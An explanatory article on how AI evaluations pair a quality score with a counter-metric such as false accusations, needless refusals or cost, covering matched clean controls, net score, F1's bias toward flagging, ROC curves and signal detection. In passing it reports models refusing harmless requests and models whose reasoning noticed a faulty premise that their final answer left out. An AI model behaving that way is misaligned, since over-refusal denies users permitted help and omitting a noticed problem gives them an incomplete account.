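# Paired quality and cost metrics in AI evaluation: how they are reported and how their trade-offs are read

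## What is a paired metric, and why is one score not enough?

A paired metric is a quality score that evaluators report with a second number, the counter-metric, which measures errors or expense that may come with a higher score. In AI evaluation, the quality score is typically the share of errors a system finds or the share of questions it answers correctly. The counter-metric may be the share of correct work the system wrongly flags as faulty, the share of harmless requests it refuses, or the cost of running it. Evaluators need both numbers because many quality scores can rise without the system getting better at its task.

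Recall is the share of faulty items that a checker flags. A checker that flags every item therefore has 100% recall, the same as a perfect checker, but it is useless because its output doesn't show which items are faulty.

Some systems achieve high recall, meaning they catch most of the faulty items, by flagging almost everything. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for invented references in bibliographies, and found that small language models with downloadable weights flagged more than 95% of all entries. The paper described the resulting high recall as "carrying no information". *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 48 faulty and 48 sound backtests, which are simulations of a trading strategy on past prices. Three of the models caught all 48 faulty backtests and so had equal recall, but they wrongly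 flagged 0, 8 and 38 of the sound ones, even though they had been told that sound backtests were common.

### Four outcomes and the rates that follow from them

A yes/no judgment has four possible outcomes: flagging a faulty item (a true positive, TP), passing a faulty item (a false negative, FN), flagging a clean item (a false positive, FP) and passing a clean item (a true negative, TN). A "faulty" item here is anything the system is supposed to flag, such as a proof with a mistake, a harmful request or a machine-written essay. A false positive is a false accusation when the flag means that a person or a piece of work is at fault.

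From the four counts evaluators compute:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of faulty items that the system flags.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of clean items that the system flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are correct.
- Base rate = (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN), the share of all items that are faulty.

The names vary by field. Medical researchers call recall "sensitivity" and report "specificity", which is one minus the false-positive rate. Kim and colleagues call recall the "detection rate".

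The checker that flags everything scores so well on recall because the formula leaves out clean items, so flagging them can't lower the score. The false-positive rate is calculated only from clean items, so a checker that never flags anything gets a perfect 0%. Suppose a third checker flags a random 90% of items. On average, its recall and false-positive rate will both be 90%, and its precision will equal the base rate. A recall of 90% is therefore impressive only if the false-positive rate is much lower.

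Many systems give each item a suspicion score *s* and flag it when *s* reaches some threshold *t*. Recall is the share of faulty items with *s* ≥ *t*, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean items with *s* ≥ *t*. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so both rates rise or stay the same. The pair (false-positive rate, recall) at one threshold is the system's operating point, and its operating points at all thresholds trace its ROC curve. A language model that answers only "faulty" or "clean" has no visible threshold and shows a single operating point for each prompt. On a sample of 150 references, Kim and colleagues moved the same model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points by changing only the wording of the prompt.

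### Two checkers, neither of them better

Suppose two checkers review the same 100 faulty and 100 clean items. Checker A catches 90 of the faulty items and wrongly flags 20 of the clean ones. Checker B catches 70 and wrongly flags 5.

| | Checker A | Checker B | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items flagged (TP) | 90 | 70 | 100 |
| Faulty items passed (FN) | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Clean items flagged (FP) | 20 | 5 | 100 |
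| Clean items passed (TN) | 80 | 95 | 0 |
| Recall | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% | 100% |
| Precision | 82% | 93% | 50% |

A's precision is 90 / (90 + 20), or about 82%, and B's is 70 / (70 + 5), or about 93%. Both figures hold only when half of the items are faulty, and both fall as faults become rarer. A has the better recall and B the better false-positive rate. Replacing B with A would find 20 more faults but wrongly flag 15 more clean items. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm missed faults and false positives do, which the table doesn't show.

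*HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark for detecting invented claims in scientific peer reviews, reports a real pair of this sort, recall and false-positive rate. Experts had identified 20 such cases among 1,161 genuine reviews. A version of the open model Qwen3-32B that the researchers had trained for the task found all 20, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. Claude Opus 4.7, working from a prompt alone, found 17 (85%), with a false-positive rate of 0.3%. The trained detector therefore found three more cases but wrongly flagged roughly 250 more reviews. *HalluPeer* treats recall as the primary measure and recommends the trained detector as a first screen, which is reasonable if someone will read all 272 reviews it flags. An editor who planned to confront reviewers based on a flag would surely prefer Claude Opus 4.7. The difference of three cases is also not very reliable, since there were only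 20 to find.

Some comparisons don't require judging which error is more harmful. Suppose checker C catches 65 faulty items and wrongly flags 10 clean ones. B catches more faulty items and wrongly flags fewer clean ones, so there is no reason to use C. One system *dominates* another when it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The systems that no other system dominates form the *Pareto frontier*, which here consists of A and B.

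The checker that flags everything is also on the frontier. Its recall of 100% is higher than A's or B's, so neither dominates it. Only a checker that caught every fault with fewer false positives would remove it. Being on the frontier is therefore a weak distinction, because the frontier leaves out systems that nobody should want but may still include some that hardly anyone wants.

Of the thirteen citation checkers for which Kim and colleagues published figures, seven are not on the frontier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dominates all seven, with a recall of 91.6% and a false-positive rate of 16.1%. One of the seven, DeepSeek-V3.2, has almost the same recall, 91.1%, but flags 70.2% of genuine references. The six checkers on the frontier range from a simple lookup of each reference's registered identifier, which catches 21.8% of the invented references and flags 4.3% of the genuine ones, to Sonnet 4.6.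 Claude Opus 4.7 is also on the frontier, with a recall of 90.6% and a false-positive rate of 15.4%, but its differences from Sonnet are too small to support much of a conclusion. When the researchers ran the same two models four months earlier, the false-positive rates were 7.2% for Opus and 12.7% for Sonnet.

Choosing among the remaining options requires a criterion that the measurements don't supply. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which applies the method to accuracy and running cost, sets a minimum accuracy and a maximum cost, which rule out parts of the frontier. Here, a maximum of 10% on false accusations would exclude A and keep B. A minimum of 80% on recall would do the opposite, so anyone who required both would need a third checker.

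A system can improve on both numbers at once. Ulesov and colleagues first asked the model DeepSeek V4 Flash to audit backtest code without telling it which kinds of flaw to look for. It caught 35 of 48 faulty items and wrongly flagged 45 of 48 clean ones. When the prompt listed the flaw types and warned that clean items were common, the model caught all 48 faulty items and flagged no clean ones. The second prompt therefore dominates the first, meaning it did better on both metrics. The items were synthetic and the flaws were planted, so the perfect result is only weak evidence of how the model would perform on real trading code.

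### Grove's paired indicators

The advice to measure in pairs is older than AI evaluation and comes from factory management. Andrew Grove, then president of the chipmaker Intel, gave it in *High Output Management* (1983). Grove argued that an indicator directs managers' attention to whatever it monitors. A manager who starts to measure inventory carefully will drive it down, which is good until stocks become so lean that any change in demand produces a shortage. Grove advised guarding against overreaction "by pairing indicators, so that together both effect and counter-effect are measured" (page 17, reproduced in Leadership Library's *High Output Management*). For inventory, that means monitoring both its level and the incidence of shortages (the book's next sentence, quoted in a reader's review, *'High Output Management' by Andrew S. Grove*, 2016). Grove extended the rule to office work,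 where the easy things to count are quantities, so the paired indicator should measure quality.

A case in Hauser and Katz's *Metrics* (1998) shows what happens without the second indicator. A telephone service centre measured how quickly its staff picked up, how many calls they handled per hour and how often they put a customer on hold. All the figures improved dramatically, but customers stayed dissatisfied. Staff were rushing callers and giving the most convenient answer, and some hung up on a customer or two to improve their numbers. The firm then began to record what each call was about, and after six months found that 23% of calls were about a problem the same customer had already raised. Once it worked on reducing that share, satisfaction began to rise and the number of calls fell. Hauser and Katz merged the experience of several firms into one story, so it illustrates the mechanism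 but does not measure the size of the effect.

In both cases, the problem starts when people who know the indicator work toward it. AI developers do the same when they tune a model toward a benchmark. But recall was also uninformative for the small models that flagged nearly every reference, though nothing in the test rewarded them for high recall. Evaluators therefore need the counter-metric even when nobody is gaming the score.

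### Errors and resources

AI evaluations pair quality with several kinds of cost. For detectors of machine-written text, the cost is falsely accusing human writers, and Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, weigh that risk against the detection of AI text. For safety training, it is the refusal of harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) explains that the test sets XSTest and OR-Bench measure this with prompts that sound risky but are not. For question answering, it is a wrong answer given when the system could have abstained (declined to answer). Excess length is also a cost, and Anthropic noted that some of Claude Opus 5's responses on sensitive topics were longer and more detailed than desirable. Price can separate systems of nearly equal quality. On a test of scientific data analysis that Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran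 in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the price of GPT-5, which scored 30%. Time is another cost, and *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) plots the quality of research agents against time separately from money.

A cost metric can measure errors, such as false accusations, needless refusals and wrong answers, or resources, such as output length, money and time. Which of these it measures affects how one reads the pair.

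The cost metric can count the opposite error on the same decision that the quality score measures. If a refusal is treated as a flag on a request, refusing a harmful request is a true positive, refusing a harmless one is a false positive, and fulfilling a harmful one is a false negative. A model that refuses everything is like a checker that flags everything. Anthropic found a milder version of this pattern in tests of cybersecurity requests to its coding tool, where Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Abstention fits the scheme less neatly, because a system that may say "I don't know" has three options instead of two. For all these pairs, the ideal is to make neither error, and the evaluator must include cases where the flag, the refusal or the answer would be wrong.

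A resource is different because the system uses it on every item, including those it gets right. Zero is not a sensible target, and using the maximum does not guarantee a perfect score the way flagging everything guarantees perfect recall. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort, which makes a model work longer before it answers, lowered accuracy in most of their runs. Resource use is easier to measure because it can be metered, and nobody has to establish which items are clean. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, gives the cost of a task as *p*<sub>in</sub>*x* + *p*<sub>out</sub>*y*, where *x* and *y* are the numbers of tokens (word fragments) that the model reads and writes, and *p*<sub>in</sub> and *p*<sub>out</sub> are the provider's prices per token. By this formula, a longer answer costs more. The formula does not cover every drawback of length, because a long answer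 also takes up the reader's time and may contain details that it should have left out.

Researchers often leave out cost measurements, even though they are easy to make. *PACE* (2026) examined 474 comparisons between teams of cooperating AI agents and simpler baselines. In 353 of them (74%), the team was no more accurate than the baseline. To dominate the team, a baseline must also use no more of any resource, but cost data for both sides were available in only 79 of the 353. The baseline cost no more than the team in 51 of these and more in the other 28. The baseline therefore certainly dominates on accuracy and cost in 11% of the 474 comparisons, and most of the rest lack the data needed to tell.

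## How does a benchmark measure false accusations?

To count false accusations, a benchmark needs clean items, and the most informative ones are near-copies of its faulty items. Such a copy is a clean control: it lacks the fault but matches the faulty item in everything else. A benchmark of this kind works as follows:

1. The researchers take a sound item, such as a working program.
2. They copy it and plant one fault in the copy.
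3. They keep everything else the same, including the topic, the style and, as far as possible, the length.
4. They show the system one version at a time and record whether it flags that version.
5. They credit the system with the pair only if it flags the faulty version and clears the clean one.

In the backtest benchmark of Ulesov and colleagues, for example, one clean control bases each trade on past data, executes it at the next opening price and deducts costs. In the faulty copy, a few changed lines make the strategy buy whenever the price is about to rise, which no real trader could know. Researchers can also start with an item that has a real fault and use its repaired version as the clean control.

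Matching matters because faulty and clean items from different sources tend to differ in many ways. If the faulty programs in a test are mostly long and the clean ones short, a checker that flags long programs will have high recall and a low false-positive rate. *Vul-RAG* (2024), which collected vulnerable functions and their patched versions, found that some older datasets paired vulnerable code with dissimilar clean code of a very different length. Unmatched clean items may also be too easy. A suspicious reviewer will find little to object to in a short, simple program, so a test made of such programs would understate how often the reviewer falsely accuses people whose work is complicated.

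Even matched versions of a function can differ in more than the fault. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, found that the patched function was longer in 87.5% of their pairs. A system that saw both versions together could usually identify the vulnerable one by choosing the shorter one. Showing one version at a time makes this harder and is closer to real reviewing, where the reviewer has no corrected copy for comparison.

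Each pair has four possible outcomes:

| | Clean version cleared | Clean version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Faulty version flagged** | Correct pair | Both flagged |
| **Faulty version cleared** | Both cleared | Reversed pair |

A system that flags too readily will flag both the clean and the faulty version in some pairs, and one that flags too rarely will clear both. In a reversed pair, the system flags the clean version and misses the fault in the other.

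### How prompts and roles change the number of accusations

Ulesov and colleagues made 48 pairs, six for each of eight kinds of flaw, and presented every item both as code and as a prose description. They used three prompts. The open prompt did not say which flaws to look for, the closed prompt listed the eight kinds, and the clean-aware prompt added that sound backtests were common. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave these results, each out of 48:

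| Prompt | Faulty prose caught | Clean prose flagged | Faulty code caught | Clean code flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 39 | 18 | 35 | 45 |
| Closed | 48 | 1 | 48 | 10 |
| Clean-aware | 48 | 0 | 48 | 0 |

With the open prompt, the model cleared only three clean code items, so it judged at most three code pairs correctly. It flagged more clean items than faulty ones. One likely reason is that the clean controls contain safeguards a careful researcher would write, which the model often misclassified as flaws. In one case it flagged trading costs as unrealistic and cited the line that set realistic ones. Without a clean control, a reader could easily have taken such an error for a real flaw in the code.

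Listing the flaws cut the false accusations on code from 45 to 10, and the warning removed the remaining 10.

The warning worked better for some models than for others. Three models reached 100% recall on code, with false-positive rates of 0% for DeepSeek, 17% for GPT-4.1 mini and 79% for GPT-4o mini. The fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, caught 42 faulty items and flagged no clean ones. It had lower recall than GPT-4.1 mini but also a lower false-positive rate, so neither model is better on both measures.

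In another comparison, the researchers changed only the role the prompt assigned to DeepSeek. It flagged none of the 48 clean code items as an "auditor", one as a "quant reviewer", five as a "skeptical reviewer" and six as a "risk manager". It caught all 48 faulty items in the first three roles and 46 as a risk manager. The role therefore affected false accusations more than recall, although the counts are small and the difference between five and six is not meaningful.

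Ignoring flags that the model is unsure about would not eliminate false accusations. Of the verdicts on clean items that the model gave with the highest stated confidence, 35% were false accusations.

Models make similar errors on faults that nobody planted. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked twelve models to review chip-design code in 114 matched pairs. In 97 pairs, the faulty version was a real failure by a code-writing model, and in the other 17, engineers wrote the fault by hand. Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty versions, but the share of correct versions that models rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. Together, the models rejected correct code 325 times and missed faults 59 times. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% of the faults and rejected only 1.8% of the correct versions, so high recall does not require many false accusations.

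Part of the problem in Mahmud's test came from the standard answer format, which required a verdict before an explanation. In 15 responses, the model gave its verdict, worked through the code and then reached the opposite conclusion. Asking three of the weaker models to reason step by step before deciding raised their accuracy by 11 to 16 percentage points, mostly because they rejected correct code less often. Asking for the same reasoning after the verdict did not help.

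### What a system scores if it ignores the fault

A suspicious system will get some pairs right by luck. To find out how many, Cichoń and Dmitruk compared models with a null model, an imaginary system that flags every version with the same probability *p*, whether or not it is faulty. Its two verdicts on a pair are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

- Both flagged: *p* × *p* = *p*²
- Both cleared: (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*) = (1 − *p*)²
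- Correct pair: *p* × (1 − *p*)
- Reversed pair: (1 − *p*) × *p*

Under the null model, correct and reversed pairs are equally likely. A coin toss (*p* = 0.5) produces 25% of each, so a system that gets 25% of pairs right may have no ability. The *net score* corrects for this by subtracting the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones. The null model's net score is zero at every value of *p*.

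The net score also equals recall minus the false-positive rate. Recall is the share of pairs in which the system flags the faulty version, so it includes the correct pairs and the pairs with both versions flagged. The false-positive rate is the share in which the system flags the clean version, so it includes the reversed pairs and the pairs with both flagged. Subtracting cancels the pairs with both flagged and leaves correct minus reversed. *AEGIS* (2026) calls this difference the "vulnerability prediction score", and *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses "discrimination" for catches minus false alarms on matched correct answers.

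Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 68 models on pairs of C and C++ functions. Each pair contains a version with a security vulnerability and a version from after the fix. They ran each model three times on each version and took the majority verdict. The table shows some of the results on their main set of 1,000 pairs. For comparison, it also includes a checker that flags every function. F1, in the last column, is a common summary of precision and recall.

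| Model | Both flagged | Both cleared | Correct | Reversed | Net score (points) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 53.0% | 17.9% | 25.4% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.3% | 27.1% | 17.7% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.3% | 23.7% | 20.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 0.590 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.9% | 5.1% | 11.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 0.672 |
| DeepHat-V1-7B | 99.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.3 | 0.667 |
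| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.667 |

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, has more correct pairs than Claude Opus 4.8, but Opus has the higher net score. Qwen3-8B also has about six times as many reversed pairs, which suggests that luck explains much of its apparent lead in correct pairs.

Few of the models could reliably tell the two versions apart. For 37 of the 68, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the highest score was about 22 points. Most models got fewer pairs correct than random guessing would, because they usually gave both versions the same verdict.

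The null model is not exact, because for 64 of the 68 models the two verdicts agreed more often than independent verdicts would. This could happen if a model were more likely to flag some functions than others, but the fix made no difference to its verdicts. It would flag both versions of a suspicious-looking function and clear both versions of a harmless-looking one. Its correct and reversed pairs would still be equally common, so its net score would still be zero. Even when the verdicts aren't independent, therefore, the net score tests whether a model responds to the fault.

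### Why F1 rewards frequent flagging

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a type of average that stays low if either of them is low. In terms of the four counts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 does include false positives, so it might seem to guard against indiscriminate flagging. But consider the null model on a set with as many clean items as faulty ones. Its recall is *p* and, as with any random flagging, its precision equals the base rate, which is 0.5 here. Hence:

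F1 = 2 × 0.5 × *p* / (0.5 + *p*) = 2*p* / (1 + 2*p*)

The null model's F1 is 0.17 when *p* is 0.1, 0.5 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.67 when the model flags everything. The model can therefore quadruple its F1 by flagging more, without getting any better at finding faults.

For a system that does respond to faults, let *q* be its flag rate, the share of all items it flags, and let *d* be its net score as a fraction. On matched pairs, recall is *q* + *d*/2 and the false-positive rate is *q* − *d*/2. Putting these into the formula gives:

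F1 = (2*q* + *d*) / (1 + 2*q*)

GPT-5.2 had a flag rate of 0.884 and a net score of 0.092, which gives an F1 of (1.768 + 0.092) / 2.768, or 0.672, as in the table. At any fixed net score below 1, F1 rises with the flag rate. A system that flags half of the items needs a net score of 0.33 to match the F1 of one that flags everything, and none of the 68 models had a net score that high.

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven of the models on six sets of pairs, which gave 42 combinations. They measured how similarly different scores ranked these combinations, on a scale where +1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. F1 had a correlation of +0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions, but only +0.16 with the share of pairs it judged correctly. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 on five of the six sets, but it judged only 8% to 12% of the pairs in those sets correctly.

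The +0.86 arises partly because the flag rate is in the formula. It is so high here because the models' flag rates varied widely while their net scores were all low. F1 is less misleading when systems are good at the task. A system with a net score near 1 must flag nearly all faulty items and hardly any clean ones, so it can raise its F1 only slightly by flagging more.

Having equal numbers of faulty and clean items adds to the problem. If only 1% of items were faulty, a checker that flagged everything would have a precision of 1% and an F1 of about 0.02. Matched pairs are good for measuring false accusations, but F1 summarises the results poorly.

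### Models that rarely accuse

On some benchmarks, models make few false accusations. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) uses pairs of clean and faulty requests to test whether AI shopping and recommendation assistants notice a faulty premise. In one pair, the user asks about a book and names its publisher, correctly in the clean request and incorrectly in the faulty one. Eleven models each received 400 pairs, for a total of 4,400 clean and 4,400 faulty requests. They criticised 24 of the clean requests (0.55%) and noticed the fault in 2,176 of the faulty ones (49.45%).

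The models judged 2,158 pairs correctly. These counts imply that they criticised both versions in 18 pairs, neither in 2,218, and only the clean one in 6. The net score is 48.9 points, far above any score in the vulnerability study. Yet F1 is 0.66, slightly below the 0.67 of a checker that flags everything. On F1 alone, assistants that almost never make a false accusation would look no better than one that accuses every user.

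The task probably explains much of the difference from the backtest and vulnerability tests. In those tests, the models had to audit an item and report whether it was faulty, whereas here they had to answer a request and nothing prompted them to look for faults. The researchers could read the reasoning of seven models. In 6,625 of these models' responses, or 27% of those in which the reasoning identified the faulty premise, the final answer didn't mention it. This suggests that some of the misses came from reluctance to object rather than failure to see the problem.

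The detection rate also varied widely with the kind of fault. Across the full benchmark, the models detected the fault in 77% of requests that depended on unavailable information, such as an article's reading time when the data didn't include it. They detected it in only 10% of requests that left out something necessary, such as how much weight a gym bench had to hold.

Reporting the figure as 0.55% makes it look more certain than it is. Three language models judged whether each response contained a criticism, and all three were also being tested. In a check of 500 responses, people agreed with these judges about detection 95.2% of the time. Although agreement was high, the 4.8% disagreement is much larger than 0.55%. Language models also wrote the clean requests, which may be tidier than those of real users.

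### Verdicts that never arrive

A system can have a low false-positive rate because it often gives no verdict. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), AI agents write programs that check solutions to tasks. Each program should accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. *VerifierBench* treats acceptance as the positive verdict, so a false positive is an invalid solution that the program accepts.

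One of the benchmark's measures is the share of attacks that a program accepts, where an attack is an invalid solution designed to trick the program. In this measure, a crash or timeout counts the same as a correct rejection. The programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 46 of 796 attacks, or 5.8%, but gave no valid verdict on another 82. If they had accepted those too, the rate would have been 16.1%.

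On tasks that involved changing software, 17 of the 19 models had an attack acceptance rate of 0.0%, though some of their programs were good and others were almost useless. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the 17, but its programs accepted only 4.3% of valid solutions and rejected only 69.9% of invalid ones.

A program can also reach 0% by rejecting everything. In detailed records for nine models, programs that rejected every solution they received accounted for 88% to 96% of wrongly rejected valid solutions. The average rate of wrong rejections is therefore a poor guide to how a typical program behaves.

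Yin and colleagues expose both problems with a main score that adds the percentage of valid solutions accepted to the percentage of invalid ones rejected, then subtracts 100. If a program always gives a verdict, this equals the net score in percentage points. Always accepting or always rejecting scores zero. A missing verdict counts as a failure whether the solution is valid or invalid, so a program that never gives one scores −100. On the software tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −25.9, which is worse than the zero a program would get by rejecting everything.

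Missing verdicts can also come from the test's settings. When Cichoń and Dmitruk limited answers to 1,024 tokens, GPT-5.2 failed to reach a verdict in 19.3% of attempts. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, it always gave one. If evaluators count such failures as "not flagged", a tight limit will make a model look less prone to false accusations. They can avoid this by reporting missing verdicts separately, as Cichoń and Dmitruk did.

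### Easy faults and clean items that aren't clean

Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Mahmud compared the two on the same 42 chip designs. Each artificial fault was a single automatic change, such as a swapped operator. Twelve models missed 28 of 504 real faults but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. The false-positive rate was nearly the same in both conditions (22% and 21%), as expected, because both used the same clean versions. Artificial faults can therefore inflate recall without affecting the measured rate of false accusations. That rate may be too low, however, if the clean items are artificial, as they are in the backtest benchmark.

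Many of these benchmarks are also small. With 48 clean items, one false accusation changes the rate by 2.1 percentage points, and a model that makes none could still have a true rate of several percent. On a set of 200 vulnerability pairs, Cichoń and Dmitruk regard a three-point difference in correct pairs as noise.

A harder problem is that a "clean" item may contain a fault that the researchers don't know about. A function may still have a second vulnerability after the first is fixed, and a published paper may have errors of its own. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 test items and counted every other finding as a false positive, even if it was correct. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which tested models that check answers against source texts, shows how misleading such a count can be. People reviewed 25 of the apparent false positives and found no genuine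 false alarms. In 22 cases the model had found a different, real error, two cases were labelling mistakes, and one was unclear.

Researchers can reduce this problem by checking items beforehand. *Vul-RAG* verified its patched functions instead of assuming that a patch makes code safe. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their original 267 tasks because the source material was defective. Mahmud ran every chip design in a simulator and still found six pairs in which the supposedly faulty version worked correctly. Before being removed, those six pairs accounted for half of the faults that models appeared to miss.

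Another approach is to examine the flags afterwards. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent research papers and had AI reviewers assess the unaltered papers as well. They sorted each objection to an unaltered paper into confirmed issues, false positives and ambiguous cases. Most of the twelve reviewers had false-positive rates below 10%. These rates are shares of the objections, not of the unaltered papers. A reviewer that made two false objections to a paper would have a rate of only about 6% if it also made 30 justified ones.

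A flag on a faulty item can also be a false accusation if the reason given is wrong. *Beyond True or False* (2026) found that 30.3% of models' correct verdicts on vulnerabilities rested on incorrect reasoning, so it counts a flag on vulnerable code as a success only if the explanation is sound. It also does not count a flag on patched code as a false alarm if the model raises a different concern. This avoids penalising models for finding a second fault, but the result then depends on how well the evaluators can tell genuine concerns from invented ones.

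Matched pairs offer some protection against lucky hits even when nobody reads the explanations. If a model flags a faulty item for an invented reason, it will often flag the clean version for the same reason and lose credit for the pair. In Mahmud's test, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty versions but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. It also rejected 41% of the correct versions.

Some pairs may be impossible to judge from the code the system is given. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite earlier research showing that many functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, so the function alone isn't enough to tell whether it is vulnerable. They did not measure how well people do on their pairs. They found that a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could rank the vulnerable version above the patched one in 78% of pairs of similar length, so the function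 text contains some usable information that the models' verdicts don't reflect. However, the classifier seems to have relied on code that patches typically add, and it did little better than chance when a patch had removed code. The low net scores in the vulnerability study are good evidence that the models rarely responded to the fix, but they don't show how much better a careful human reviewer would have done.

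## How can two systems with different thresholds be compared?

Checker A, from the first section, catches 90% of faulty items and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones. Checker B catches 70% and wrongly flags 5%. A may simply flag more readily than B, without being any better at telling faulty items from clean ones. If both checkers give every item a suspicion score, an evaluator can find out by varying their thresholds and comparing the ROC curves. If they return only verdicts, the evaluator needs either more data or an assumption about the missing scores.

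### Drawing and comparing the curves

Suppose checker P scores five faulty and five clean items. To draw its curve, the evaluator sorts the items from most to least suspicious and lowers the threshold past one item at a time:

| Threshold | Item at this score | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Faulty | 20% | 0% |
| 0.90 | Faulty | 40% | 0% |
| 0.85 | Faulty | 60% | 0% |
| 0.70 | Clean | 60% | 20% |
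| 0.60 | Clean | 60% | 40% |
| 0.55 | Faulty | 80% | 40% |
| 0.40 | Clean | 80% | 60% |
| 0.30 | Faulty | 100% | 60% |
| 0.20 | Clean | 100% | 80% |
| 0.10 | Clean | 100% | 100% |

On a graph with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis, each faulty item moves the curve up by a fifth and each clean item moves it right by a fifth. The curve depends only on how the scores rank the items, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. Evaluators can therefore compare checkers whose scores run on different scales.

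Two more checkers, Q and R, score the same items. Q ranks one clean item first, then all five faulty ones, then the other four clean ones. R ranks four faulty items first, then a clean one, then the last faulty one. The table shows the highest recall each can reach without exceeding a given false-positive rate.

| Highest false-positive rate allowed | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0% | 80% |
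| 20% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Area under the curve | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

R's curve dominates the other two because its recall is at least as high at every false-positive rate and higher at some, so R is the best choice wherever the user sets the threshold. The curves of P and Q cross. P is better for a user who can't accept any false accusations, and Q is better for one who can accept a false-positive rate of 20%.

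The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. P and Q each rank the faulty item higher in 20 of the 25 possible pairs, so their areas are equal, even though almost every user would prefer one to the other.

### Getting more than one point from a verdict

An evaluator has several ways to get more than one operating point from a language model that returns only verdicts.

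One way to get a continuous score is to read the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers before it picked one. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, use the probability of "yes" as the score and note that the verdict keeps only one bit of that information. But many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, as Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) note in *VERDI*. When a model has to answer in a structured format, the probabilities also tend to exceed 0.999, which leaves little range in which to set a threshold. In three Qwen3.5 models, the probabilities were higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones.

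Another way is to ask the model how confident it is. *Categorizing Mathematical Concepts with LLM Voting Ensembles in Mathswitch* (2026) turns a "yes" with a confidence of 90 into a score of 90 and a "no" with the same confidence into 10, then averages the scores of three models. This works only if the stated confidence varies.

An evaluator with several judges can count their votes. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods of judging whether AI agents had completed tasks on a phone. Each method gives only a verdict of "success" or "failure", so counting the "success" verdicts would give each attempt a score from 0 to 6.

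An evaluator with only one model can ask it the same question about each item eight times, with some randomness in its answers, and count how often it flags the item. Setting the threshold at one or more flags, two or more, and so on produces up to eight points on the trade-off curve.

Changing the prompt also produces new points, but they may not belong to one curve. When DeepSeek's prompt named the possible flaws, both of its error rates fell, which a change of threshold alone cannot achieve. By contrast, when Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, told two small models to answer conservatively, they declined 8% to 11% of the questions, and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether their answers were right.

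### Separating ability from readiness to flag

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two qualities even when each system has only one operating point. It does so with two quantities:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ [z(recall) + z(false-positive rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. The theory assumes that the scores of clean items and the scores of faulty items form two normal curves of equal width, with the faulty items centred at a higher score. The distance between the two centres is d′, which measures the ability to tell faulty from clean. The criterion *c* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. It is negative when the threshold is below the midpoint, which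 makes the system flag more readily, and positive when the threshold is above it.

| | z(recall) | z(false-positive rate) | d′ | c | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 1.282 | −0.842 | 2.12 | −0.22 | 0.70 |
| Checker B | 0.524 | −1.645 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

The checkers have nearly the same ability but different thresholds. If A raised its threshold until it wrongly flagged only 5% of clean items, as B does, the theory predicts that A would catch 68% of faulty ones, compared with B's 70%. With only 100 items of each kind, the standard error of each d′ is above 0.2, so a difference this small can't be distinguished from chance.

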